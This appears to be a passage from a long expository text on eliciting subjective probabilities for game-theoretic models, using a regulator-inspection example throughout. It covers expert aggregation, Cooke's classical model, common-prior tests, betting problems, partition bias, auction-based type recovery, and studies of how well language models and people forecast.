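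Whatever the protocol, the analyst should not average the experts' percentiles. If one expert's 90 per cent range for d runs from 0.2 to 0.3 and another's from 0.8 to 0.9, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 0.5 to 0.6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions keeps both possibilities. The choice also affects single estimates. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from using the median of the averaged distribution.

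### Test questions and weights

In the classical model, experts answer test questions from their own field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. The regulator could use the results of staged violations at other plants, if its experts haven't seen them. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question, which divides the possible answers into four ranges. The true values should fall in those ranges 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

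Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. With N questions, let sₖ be the share of true values in range k and pₖ the share that should be there. The analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

and looks up the probability that an accurate expert would get a value of T at least this large, using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the expert's accuracy score. With ten questions, it falls quickly as more true values land outside the expert's 90 per cent ranges:

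| True values in the four ranges | T | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher when her ranges are narrower. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her accuracy falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the test questions.

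Suppose expert A has an accuracy score of 0.55 and an information score of 1, while expert B, who gives narrower ranges, has an accuracy score of 0.10 and an information score of 2. Multiplying each expert's scores gives 0.55 for A and 0.20 for B, so A gets 73 per cent of the weight. If A's mean for d is 0.6 and B's is 0.9, the combined mean is 0.68 and the regulator inspects 49 per cent of the time. With equal weights, the mean would be 0.75 and the inspection rate 44 per cent. If B fell below the cut-off, d would be 0.6 and the inspection rate 56 per cent.

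Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether such weights give experts a reason to report honestly on each question. Cooke's scores are proper only in the long run, over a whole set of questions. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke defended scoring over a whole set with an example in which two forecasters each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. Both use every probability from 5 to 95 per cent equally often. When the first says 65 per cent, it rains 65 per cent of the time. When the second gives any figure above 50 per cent, it always rains, and when he gives one below 50, it never does. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, but he gets 0.835 on a quadratic score where higher is better, while the first gets 0.665.

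The quadratic score is right to reward the second forecaster, since he separates wet days from dry ones perfectly. Anyone who had seen his record could convert his forecasts into certainties. But a regulator who enters an expert's figure for d directly into 1/(3d) needs the expert's stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, and the classical model tests for this.

### How accurate are the experts?

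Cooke and colleagues collected 49 professional studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5 per cent level, a level at which only about one in twenty accurate experts should fail. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) covers an earlier set of 33 of these studies and reports that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. An expert can fail because her ranges are too narrow, too wide or consistently too high or low. Overconfidence is one of the most common biases in Renooij's review, and it is worst for probabilities near 0 and 1.

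The failure rate may be somewhat inflated because the test treats the questions as independent. If ten questions concern ten plants in the same wet year, an expert who didn't foresee the rain will miss all ten for the same reason. When Calleo simulated accurate experts answering related questions, the test rejected as many as 68 per cent of them. In three real studies with related questions, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A regulator should therefore draw its test questions from different kinds of plant and different years.

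Overestimating the chance of detection can greatly reduce the regulator's payoff. If experts put d at 0.8 but its true value is 0.6, and the regulator commits to a rate just above 5/12, the firm violates every time. The regulator's expected payoff is then about −9.2, compared with about −0.6 at a rate just above 5/9.

### Do performance weights help?

If experts differ this much, giving the better ones more weight should help. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that in early comparisons, Cooke and Louis Goossens found that weighting experts by performance scored higher than weighting them equally in 44 of 45 studies. The paper criticises these comparisons for using the same questions and the same formula both to set the weights and to judge them.

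A fairer test sets the weights using some questions and scores the forecast on others. Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke instead split the questions into halves and used the weights from each half to predict the other. Performance weights then won 20 of 26 comparisons.

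Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) use a coin example to explain why in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. One expert puts the probability of heads at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and the coin has landed equally often on each side, so they deserve equal weight. If one tail is removed from the record, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives heads a probability of 0.68 and the removed tail only 0.32. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the forecast always favors the wrong outcome.

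Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80 per cent of the questions and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights had a higher product of accuracy and information than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison. Performance weights did better on this measure because their ranges were much narrower. On accuracy alone, they scored 0.43 on average, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

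That advantage is of little use to a regulator who needs only the mean of d. A study by Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke summarise, is more relevant to that regulator. It covered 75 million predictions on questions that had not been used to set the weights, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74 per cent of them. An earlier experiment that Cooke mentions found no significant difference in this respect.

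Much of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators. A separate test, *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), combined computer models and human judgement to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States. For deaths, performance weights improved the computer models' combined forecast and worsened the human one. When the researchers filled in missing forecasts with a different method, both effects reversed.

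Experts seem to differ in accuracy by more than luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the experts had differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy would have beaten 95 per cent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Identifying the better experts from a short test is harder. In an ice-sheet study with 16 test questions, seven experts' weights swung between 0 and 1 depending on which 13 questions were used to set them. For a small panel, equal weights are a reasonable default, but test questions are still worth including because they show whether the combined forecast deserves any trust.

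### Language models as experts

Several studies from 2026 tested whether language models could replace or supplement the panel. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 400 questions about population statistics on personality, health and jobs. The models gave an estimate and a 95 per cent range for each answer, but the ranges contained the survey value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but longer reasoning brought no consistent improvement. Widening the ranges according to each model's past errors brought this figure close to 95 per cent in most cases. The correction needs at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject, much like the test questions in the classical model.

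Lorenz and Fritz gave models different expert roles and asked them to predict how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given other agents' results. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average. The stated ranges were again too narrow to rely on, containing the true value in 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

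Language models' estimates can also serve as a starting point for analysing a small data set. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked models how strongly each feature, such as a house's size, affects an outcome, and combined the answers with 20 observations. Of 18 outside problems, this approach predicted better than the best standard method on six and clearly worse on four. It improved predictions for New York house sales made after the models were trained, but made them much worse for some artificial data sets whose descriptions didn't match how the data were generated.

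Asking more models adds less than asking more people. Zou and Liu found that errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that Cooke's weights were most useful when some models were unreliable on particular subjects. Weights can reduce the influence of such a model, but they can't correct an error that all the models share. If every model overestimates how often inspectors find buried waste, the regulator will inspect too rarely no matter how it combines their answers.

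## Do type probabilities have a meaning that a person can report?

An analyst can check an inspector's estimate of the detection rate by staging violations, but can't use the same method to check an estimate of the probability that a firm is an opportunist. A firm's type concerns what it would do in other circumstances and what it believes about the regulator, and these may never be observed. Some theorists therefore doubt that people have definite probabilities for types, or that an elicitor could discover them.

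### Rare and costly, or common and cheap

Suppose the regulator assigns probability p(θ) to each type θ of firm, and gets a payoff of u(a, θ) from action a, given what that type does. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ p(θ) u(a, θ).

Now multiply each type's probability by some positive number c(θ) and divide the payoffs against that type by the same number. The new probabilities may not sum to 1, so divide them all by their total, K. The expected payoff becomes

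Σ [c(θ)p(θ)/K] × [u(a, θ)/c(θ)] = (1/K) Σ p(θ) u(a, θ).

The change divides every action's expected payoff by K, so it does not affect which action is best, whatever the firm does. The two regulators below therefore behave identically. Both face a firm that is either honest or an opportunist, and v is the probability that an opportunist violates.

| | Thinks opportunists common | Thinks opportunists rare |
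|---|---|---|
| Probability of an opportunist | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Payoff when an opportunist violates undetected | −10 | −90 |
| Payoff when an inspection catches an opportunist | −6 | −54 |
| Payoff from visiting an opportunist that complies | −1 | −9 |
| Payoff from visiting an honest firm | −1 | −1 |
| Expected payoff from inspecting | −1 − 2.5v | −1.8 − 4.5v |
| Expected payoff from not inspecting | −5v | −9v |

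Both regulators are indifferent when v is 2/5, and both inspect a third of the time in equilibrium.

The ambiguity remains if every visit lowers the regulator's payoff by 1, so it does not depend on the seemingly odd assumption that a visit to a compliant opportunist lowers one regulator's payoff nine times as much. Suppose the regulator who thinks opportunists are rare loses 50 from an undetected violation and 26 from a detected one, including the 1 for the visit. Inspecting then changes its expected payoff by −1 + 0.1 × 25v. For the other regulator the change is −1 + 0.5 × 5v, which is the same.

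This does no harm if the analyst takes the probability and the payoffs from the same regulator. But if she combines one regulator's probability of 1/10 with the other's loss of 10, the regulator in her model never inspects, although each actual regulator would inspect a third of the time.

Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi (2009), in *Interdependent Preferences and Strategic Distinguishability*, show that the same problem affects what an observer can learn about the links between players' types. In their example, an object is equally likely to be worth 0 or 90 to both of two people. Each privately gets a high or a low signal, which is right two thirds of the time. The table gives two descriptions of their situation:

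| Signals | Probability | Expected value | Alternative probability | Alternative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 5/18 | 18 | 1/4 | 20 |
| First low, second high | 2/9 | 45 | 1/4 | 40 |
| First high, second low | 2/9 | 45 | 1/4 | 40 |
| Both high | 5/18 | 72 | 1/4 | 80 |

Probability times value is the same in both descriptions, so the players would make the same choices, even though the signals are correlated in one description and independent in the other. An elicitor who wants to know whether one player's type is evidence about another's has to ask the players, because she can't infer it from their choices.

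### Bets by people with a stake in the answer

Bets may not measure probability separately, even though the elicitor chooses the prize, because the prize's value to the bettor may depend on the event. Aumann raised this problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987, and Baccelli (2015) develops his example in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*. Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and she wants to know what her husband, a surgeon, thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets on the result, but money's value to Mr Smith may depend on whether his wife survives.

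| If his wife died, Mr Smith would | What his bets would suggest |
|---|---|
| Enjoy money half as much | He thinks survival twice as likely as death, even if he thinks them equally likely |
| Not care about money at all | He thinks death impossible |
| Become more cautious with money | His ranking of the events depends on the size of the prize |
| Prefer to have less money | He thinks death less likely than an impossible event |

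Mr Smith might value a sum x at x if his wife lives and at √x if she dies. Suppose he thinks the probability of her death is 1/2. With a prize of 100, he would still rather bet on a one-in-ten event in which she survives than on her death, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. An elicitor who varied the prize would notice the inconsistency. But if he instead enjoyed money half as much if she died, whatever the amount, the elicitor would notice nothing wrong, because his bets would fit a consistent set of beliefs that he does not hold.

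A regulator's staff can have the same problem. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the firm she approved is an opportunist. If it is, she will lose her job, and an extra euro will be worth twice as much to her. For a small cash prize, she would be indifferent between betting that the firm is an opportunist and betting that a probability wheel will land on blue when blue covers 40 per cent of the disc. The elicitor would therefore record 0.4 instead of 0.25.

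Savage replied to Aumann that people can consider imaginary consequences, even one in which Mrs Smith dies medically and is then restored to her husband in good health. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a less fanciful remedy, which Baccelli presents as the simplest revision of the betting method. It adds preferences about hypothetical situations to the person's actual choices. The elicitor could, for example, ask the official to imagine that the firm is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist. If she would then give up €2 payable in the honest case for €1 payable in the other, money is worth twice as much to her when the firm is an opportunist. Suppose that for the real firm she would give up only about €0.67 for the same €1. Dividing 0.67 by 2 gives odds of 1 to 3 that the firm is an opportunist, or a probability of 1/4.

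Baccelli argues that every complete solution has to go beyond choices in some way like this. That is a serious concession for economists who accept only choices as evidence of belief, but a smaller one for an elicitor, who already relies on what people tell her. She can also ask directly for a probability, or choose an expert whose job doesn't depend on the answer.

### A test for a common prior

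Even if every player reports its beliefs accurately, they may not fit together. With two players and two types each, the elicitor can check this by multiplying odds. Player 1 is a regulator with a tip about the firm (a₁) or without one (a₂), and player 2 is an opportunist (b₁) or an honest firm (b₂). If a common prior exists, write p₁₂ for the joint probability of a₁ and b₂, and so on. The regulator's odds for b₁ when it is a₁, times its odds for b₂ when it is a₂, are

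(p₁₁/p₁₂) × (p₂₂/p₂₁).

The firm's odds for a₁ when it is b₁, times its odds for a₂ when it is b₂, are

(p₁₁/p₂₁) × (p₂₂/p₁₂).

These are the same fraction, so the two products must be equal.

Suppose a regulator with a tip gives odds of 4 to 1 that the firm is an opportunist, and a regulator without one gives 3 to 2 that it is honest. The product is 4 × 3/2 = 6. If an opportunist gives 3 to 1 that the regulator has a tip, an honest firm has to give 2 to 1 that it does not. The common prior is then:

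| | Opportunist | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator has a tip | 12/25 | 3/25 |
| Regulator has no tip | 4/25 | 6/25 |

If the honest firm gives even odds instead, the product of the firm's odds is 3 × 1 = 3, and no joint distribution fits all four answers.

If every combination of types is possible, the beliefs of two players with m and k types must satisfy (m − 1)(k − 1) such conditions. With four types each, the elicitor collects 24 probabilities that must meet nine conditions. People who round their answers to the nearest 5 per cent will probably fail some of them even if their beliefs come from a common prior, so a small failure does not prove a real disagreement.

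Some failures also have no effect on play. An honest firm complies whatever it thinks about tips, so the equilibrium is the same whether it gives even odds or 2 to 1. In both cases, an opportunist violates a quarter of the time, a regulator with a tip inspects 4/9 of the time, and a regulator without one never inspects. With the common prior above, the analyst can calculate the overall frequency of violations as 16/25 × 1/4, or 16 per cent, but without a common prior she has no agreed distribution from which to calculate it.

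### For and against the common prior

Aumann defended the common prior by arguing that people with the same information should hold the same beliefs, so any difference in beliefs must come from a difference in information. Roger Myerson made a similar case in his 1991 textbook. Suppose two coaches each think their own team has a 2/3 chance of winning the match between them, and both know that the other thinks so. No difference in information can explain this, so an analyst has to assume the disagreement without explaining it. A modeller who can freely assume such disagreements can explain almost any behaviour.

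Stephen Morris replied in a 1995 review that rationality doesn't require people to start from the same probabilities, any more than it requires them to have the same tastes. Two regulators with identical files might reasonably disagree about a new industry, and may never see enough cases to agree.

Faruk Gul questioned whether the assumption means anything in many applications. It seems to describe beliefs held before types are drawn at random, but Harsanyi had acknowledged that this draw is partly artificial. The model includes the other types only to describe what people now believe about one another.

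Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, answer Gul by defining the assumption in terms of present beliefs. For two players, it amounts roughly to the absence of any aspect of their beliefs on which they openly disagree. An elicitor can express such a disagreement as a bet that both sides expect to win. In the tip example with the honest firm's even odds, let the firm pay the regulator these amounts, where a minus sign means that the regulator pays the firm:

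| | Opportunist | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator has a tip | 2 | −6 |
| Regulator has no tip | −7 | 5 |

A regulator with a tip expects to gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4, and one without a tip expects to gain 0.2. An opportunist expects to gain 0.25 and an honest firm 0.5. Both sides therefore expect to profit, whatever their types, and each knows that the other does too. If the honest firm gave odds of 2 to 1, no such bet would exist.

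Asking about the probabilities of single events can miss these disagreements. Bonanno and Nehring discuss an example of Gul's in which one person knows whether it is raining. The other puts the chance of rain at either 0.4 or 0.5, and the first person thinks these two opinions are equally likely whether or not it is raining. The odds products are 1 and 1.5, so no common prior exists. Yet there is no uncertain event for which both people's probabilities are common knowledge, so they never openly disagree about an event's probability. They openly disagree only about the value of a suitably designed bet, which one values at 0.11 and the other at 0.12.

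Bonanno and Nehring's interpretation gives the elicitor something to ask about, but it works best for two players. With three or more players, it needs a further condition, and Bonanno and Nehring are unsure whether that condition has a natural meaning of its own.

An analyst can also do without a common prior. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors*, prove that a wide class of such games have an equilibrium. Their main condition is that the players' beliefs be compatible, in a technical sense, with a single distribution under which all the types are independent. This always holds when there are finitely many types. In one of their examples, which has a continuum of types, each player thinks the other's type is normally distributed around its own. If the players disagree about the variance, no common prior exists,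 but the condition still holds.

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) keeps the common prior and attributes the conflicting beliefs to risk aversion. A cautious player acts as if bad outcomes were more likely than the prior implies, so players who share a prior but differ in their attitudes to risk can behave like players with inconsistent beliefs. This makes the model tidier, but the elicitor then has to measure each player's attitude to risk, and Liu assumes that the players know one another's attitudes.

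Another possibility is to let each player solve the game as it sees it. Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*, model people who bet on the next result of an unknown process. One has a longer record of past results, and the others don't know that anyone has extra data. Each works out an equilibrium of the game she perceives, and their strategies together need not form an equilibrium of any single game. The informed player can predict everyone else's bets and calculate what her data would be worth to a rival. To apply this to the regulator, an elicitor would need to learn everything the firm believes about the game, including any mistaken beliefs.

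### How many levels of belief to ask about

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that a single, very large set of types can contain every consistent hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Myerson concluded from this, in a passage quoted in a 2010 blog post on Bayesian games, that nobody could ever prove that a particular conflict is impossible to model with a complicated enough Bayesian game. Someone eliciting these beliefs still needs to know whether she can safely stop after two or three levels.

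Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, which Mihai Manea explains in his MIT lecture notes, suggests that type probabilities don't always have a meaning that a person can report. Two people each decide whether to join a project. If both join, each gets θ, which is equally likely to be 2/5 or −2/5. A person who joins alone gets θ − 1, and a person who stays out gets 0. Only player 1 learns θ. If it is 2/5, player 1's computer sends player 2 a message, player 2's computer confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

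If both knew that θ was 2/5, and knew that they knew it, and so on without end, joining together would be an equilibrium. In the e-mail game, nobody ever joins:

1. Player 1 stays out when θ is −2/5, because joining always loses.
2. If player 2 gets no message, the chance that θ is −2/5 is 2/3, since a lost message has a probability of 1/4 and a bad project 1/2. Player 2 stays out.
3. If player 1 sends a message and gets no confirmation, the chance that the original message got lost is 2/3. Player 2 then stays out, so joining pays at most 2/5 − 2/3, and player 1 stays out too.
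4. The same argument applies after any number of messages.

After ten messages, both players know that the project is good, know that the other knows, and could confirm several more levels of this knowledge to an elicitor. She would still get the wrong answer if she treated their knowledge as complete. According to a theorem by Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz in the same notes, the problem is general. If the possible payoffs are varied enough, any action compatible with common knowledge of rationality becomes the only sensible one after some arbitrarily small change in beliefs, possibly at very high levels. Every action in the inspection game is compatible with common knowledge of rationality, so no finite set of questions about beliefs can guarantee the inspection rate of 1/3.

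Even the whole hierarchy might not be enough. In another of Manea's examples, player 1 can take a safe 0.6 or a gamble that pays 1 if player 2 chooses left in state A or right in state B. The states are equally likely, neither player knows the state, and player 2 is indifferent between left and right. If each player has one type, the gamble wins half the time, so player 1 takes the safe option. If each player instead has two types, each type can still think the states equally likely and be sure that the other player does too, so the hierarchies are unchanged. But if one type of player 2 goes left and the other right, a type of player 1 who thinks this choice has a 2/3 chance of matching the state will gamble. An elicitor therefore also has to ask whether the players have any information that is useless on its own but informative when combined with someone else's.

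Applied models usually avoid these questions by using the small sets of types that Morris criticised. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, instead extends Harsanyi's types to players who reason through only finitely many levels. The elicitor's list of questions for such players is finite, but she has to find out at which level their reasoning stops.

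### Bets that change the game

A scoring rule bases payment on an observable event, but the elicitor may never observe a firm's type. The elicitor can ask for probabilities of violations instead, but paying for those answers can change the players' incentives.

Suppose only inspections reveal violations, and the elicitor promises the regulator a bonus worth 3 each time an inspection finds one. Inspecting a violator is then worth −3 instead of −6, which is 7 better than missing the violation. In equilibrium, the firm violates 1/(1 + 7), or 1/8, of the time, compared with 1/5 before, so the bet has changed the probability that the elicitor wanted to measure.

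Aumann and Drèze make this objection in *Assessing strategic risk*. An elicitor can offer someone a lottery on the weather without affecting the weather, but offering a player a lottery on an opponent's choice changes the game. Drèze (2005), in *Nested Identification of Subjective Probabilities*, adds that a player's strategies are part of the situation, so the analyst can't add strategies to make beliefs easier to measure. Aumann and Drèze define a player's probabilities using only the strategies she really has. Their method gives a unique expected utility, but the probabilities need not be unique. Choices in the game reveal little about them. If the regulator decides to inspect, for example, we learn only that it puts the chance of a violation at 1/5 or more.

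Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, shows that two of Savage's less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, conflict with elementary principles of game theory, and argues that this problem is more basic than the one with betting. The inspection game suggests how such a conflict can arise. Suppose the regulator's payoff from an undetected violation rises from −10 to −7 and all other payoffs stay the same. The new table is at least as good for the regulator in every cell, so a person who compared the two tables cell by cell would prefer it. But the regulator now has less reason to inspect, the violation rate rises to 1/2, and the regulator's expected payoff falls from −2 to −3.5. The cell-by-cell comparison fails because the firm's behaviour depends on the regulator's payoffs.

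An elicitor can avoid some of these effects by basing the regulator's bonus on evidence that will emerge whatever the regulator does, such as a laboratory test of river mud at the end of the year. The bonus then depends only on the firm's choice. If it adds to the regulator's utility, it leaves the equilibrium unchanged, like the cost of river pollution in the earlier example. The elicitor could also pay an outside expert who takes no part in the game. But neither method lets her pay for an honest answer about a type that never acts differently from the others.

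### Whose list of types?

The analyst also decides which types exist. *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that the same belief usually has many equivalent formulations. For example, someone who thinks an opponent is equally likely to choose either of two actions could describe one type that tosses a coin, or two equally likely types, each committed to a different action. A person therefore can't say how likely a type is until the analyst has listed the types, and the answer depends partly on that list.

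Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's stated probabilities are biased towards equal shares for the events the elicitor lists. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. The wording of a question can also imply a list. Asking whether next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week implies two possibilities and pulls answers towards 1/2, while asking which day will be hottest implies seven and pulls the answer for Sunday towards 1/7.

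*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a model in which a stated probability is a weighted average of the person's underlying judgement and an equal share. Suppose an official's underlying probability of an opportunist is 0.1, and she gives a weight of 0.4 to equal shares:

| Types on the list | Stated probability of an opportunist | Regulator's policy |
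|---|---|---|
| Honest, opportunist | 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 | Inspect a third of the time |
| Three kinds of honest firm, opportunist | 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 | Never inspect |

Nothing about the firm has changed, but the longer list moves the probability across the threshold of 1/5.

If the weight is the same for both lists, the elicitor can use the two answers to remove the bias. The answers differ by 0.10 and the equal shares differ by 1/4, so the weight is 0.4 and the underlying judgement is (0.26 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.1. But the weight may vary. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of 2003 experiments by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, supported the effect but found it more dependent on context than expected. Asking for ranges doesn't reliably help, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same bias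 in people's lower and upper probabilities.

The elicitor can at least try several lists and see whether the advice changes. She can also define types by something that doesn't depend on the list, such as whether the firm would violate at an inspection rate of 0.3. Since the policy changes only at a probability of 1/5, she could ask whether the official would rather bet on the firm being an opportunist or on a one-in-five draw from an urn. That question still presents two possibilities, however.

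### Types recovered from data

Records can sometimes replace these judgements. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (Tao and Xu, 2026) models companies that compete on price and start with different opinions about the distribution of one another's costs. After each round, all the companies learn the actual costs and update their opinions. As the rounds accumulate, their strategies approach the equilibrium they would play if they knew the true distribution, so their initial disagreement matters less and less. However, the model assumes that types become public after every round and that the companies know one another's initial opinions.

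Auctions provide a way to estimate types that never become public. Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong showed in 2000 how to recover bidders' values from the bids in first-price auctions. Let G(b) be the share of bids below b, and g(b) the rate at which that share rises at b. A bidder with value v who bids b against n − 1 independent rivals expects to gain

(v − b) × G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

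v = b + G(b)/[(n − 1)g(b)].

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the record. The analyst estimates G and g from past bids, converts each bid into a value, and uses the distribution of those values as the type prior.

Suppose that in auctions with two bidders, the bids are evenly spread from 0 to 1/2. Then G(b) is 2b, g(b) is 2, and the formula gives v = 2b. A bid of 0.3 comes from a bidder with a value of 0.6, and values are evenly spread from 0 to 1, as in the earlier example with a uniform prior. The analyst didn't have to ask the bidders what they believed about each other, because she assumed that they knew how their rivals bid and responded in the best way. She can partly test this assumption with the data, because the calculated values must rise with the bids if the bidders are playing the equilibrium in the model.

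The method also assumes that bidders care only about their average gain. If their utility is the square root of the gain, the formula for two bidders becomes v = b + G(b)/[2g(b)], and a bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.45 instead of 0.6. The same bids therefore fit both risk-neutral bidders with values up to 1 and cautious bidders with values up to 0.75. Auctions with three bidders could distinguish the two explanations if the number of bidders is unrelated to their values. The highest bids would then approach 0.67 for risk-neutral bidders and 0.6 for cautious ones.

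## How accurate are people's probabilities about other players?

An analyst can recover types from bids only if many people have already played the same kind of game. A regulator facing a new industry has to rely on someone's forecast of what a firm will do or what type it is. Researchers have checked such forecasts against decisions by public figures, choices in laboratory games and the outcomes of past disputes.

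### Forecasts built from parts

Adversarial risk analysis assumes that people forecast an opponent's action better if they first judge what the opponent wants and expects, then calculate the action from those judgements. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 96 people in Spain in April 2019. Participants forecast whether three things would happen in the next 30 days: British prime minister Theresa May calling an election, the head of Coca-Cola announcing a cannabis drink, and the tennis player Rafael Nadal entering a hard-court competition. Their pay depended partly on their accuracy.

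Each participant answered four questions about each decision. For the election, the questions were:

1. How likely is May to call an election?
2. How good would her chance of winning have to be before she would call one?
3. If she calls one, how likely is she to win?
4. How likely is she to call one, now that you have thought about it?

The second question is a standard gamble that the participant answers on May's behalf, so the lowest chance of winning that May would accept is her utility for not calling an election. A participant who thinks May's actual chance is higher than this minimum should therefore think that she is more likely than not to call an election.

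About 30 per cent of the 288 first forecasts contradicted the same person's later answers in this way, and nearly two thirds of participants contradicted themselves at least once. Thinking about the parts did little to remove the contradictions, because 69 per cent of participants kept their original forecasts. The forecasts that people changed became somewhat more accurate.

Gomez and colleagues then calculated new forecasts from the second and third answers. If b is the lowest acceptable chance of success and c is the actual chance, their four rules are:

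- **Strict expected utility:** the probability of acting is 1 if c is above b, 0 if it is below, and 1/2 if they are equal.
- **Adversarial risk analysis:** the probability is Φ((c − b)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is larger for participants who said they knew less about the subject.
- **Ratio:** the probability is c/(c + b).
- **Logit:** the probability is eᶜ/(eᶜ + eᵇ), a standard formula for people whose choices are partly random.

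In the inspection game, the firm needs a 2/3 chance of escaping detection before it will violate, so b is 2/3. The rules give these probabilities of a violation for two values of c, with s set at 0.2:

| Rule | Firm expects to escape with probability 0.8 | Firm expects to escape with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict expected utility | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial risk analysis | 75% | 9% |
| Ratio | 55% | 38% |
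| Logit | 53% | 43% |

The last three rules had better Brier scores than the participants' direct forecasts, while strict expected utility did worse. But about half of the calculated forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50 per cent. A forecast scores worse than 0.25 only when it is on the wrong side of 50 per cent. All four rules put the forecast on the same side, since each gives a probability above 50 per cent exactly when c is above b. The participants' answers therefore put the forecast on the wrong side about as often as the right one. The rules differed only in how far they moved the forecast from 50 per cent, so much of the last three rules' advantage may come from staying closer to 50 per cent.

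The researchers' own analysis fits this explanation. The three rules tended to help the worst forecasters and harm the best. The effect was strongest for the logit rule, which can't give a probability below 27 per cent or above 73. A regulator that used the logit rule and inspected whenever a violation was more than 20 per cent likely would therefore inspect every time, regardless of what its officials believed about the firm.

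Gomez and colleagues got a better score, 0.194, by averaging the calculated forecasts of the participants who were consistent on all three decisions. But with only three events, luck could easily explain a difference of this size. An independent test with more events would be valuable, partly because two of the four researchers, Jesus Rios and David Rios Insua, also co-wrote a 2015 book on adversarial risk analysis.

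### Players and observers

People who play a game may forecast it differently from people who only watch. *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games* (Palfrey and Wang, 2009) compared the two using records of an earlier experiment by Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter, in which pairs of students repeatedly chose green or red. One student in each pair did better when the colours matched and the other when they differed, so, as in the inspection game, both had reason to be unpredictable. Before each choice, the students also stated how likely their opponent was to choose green, and they were paid for these forecasts according to a proper scoring rule.

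Palfrey and Wang replayed some of these games to 48 other students, who forecast the moves one at a time. The players' own forecasts for the same rounds had been almost useless. On average, players gave green a 44 per cent probability for opponents in one role, who chose it 56 per cent of the time, and a 53 per cent probability for opponents in the other role, who chose it 43 per cent of the time. Opponents chose green half the time both when players said it was at least 90 per cent likely and when they said it was at most 10 per cent likely.

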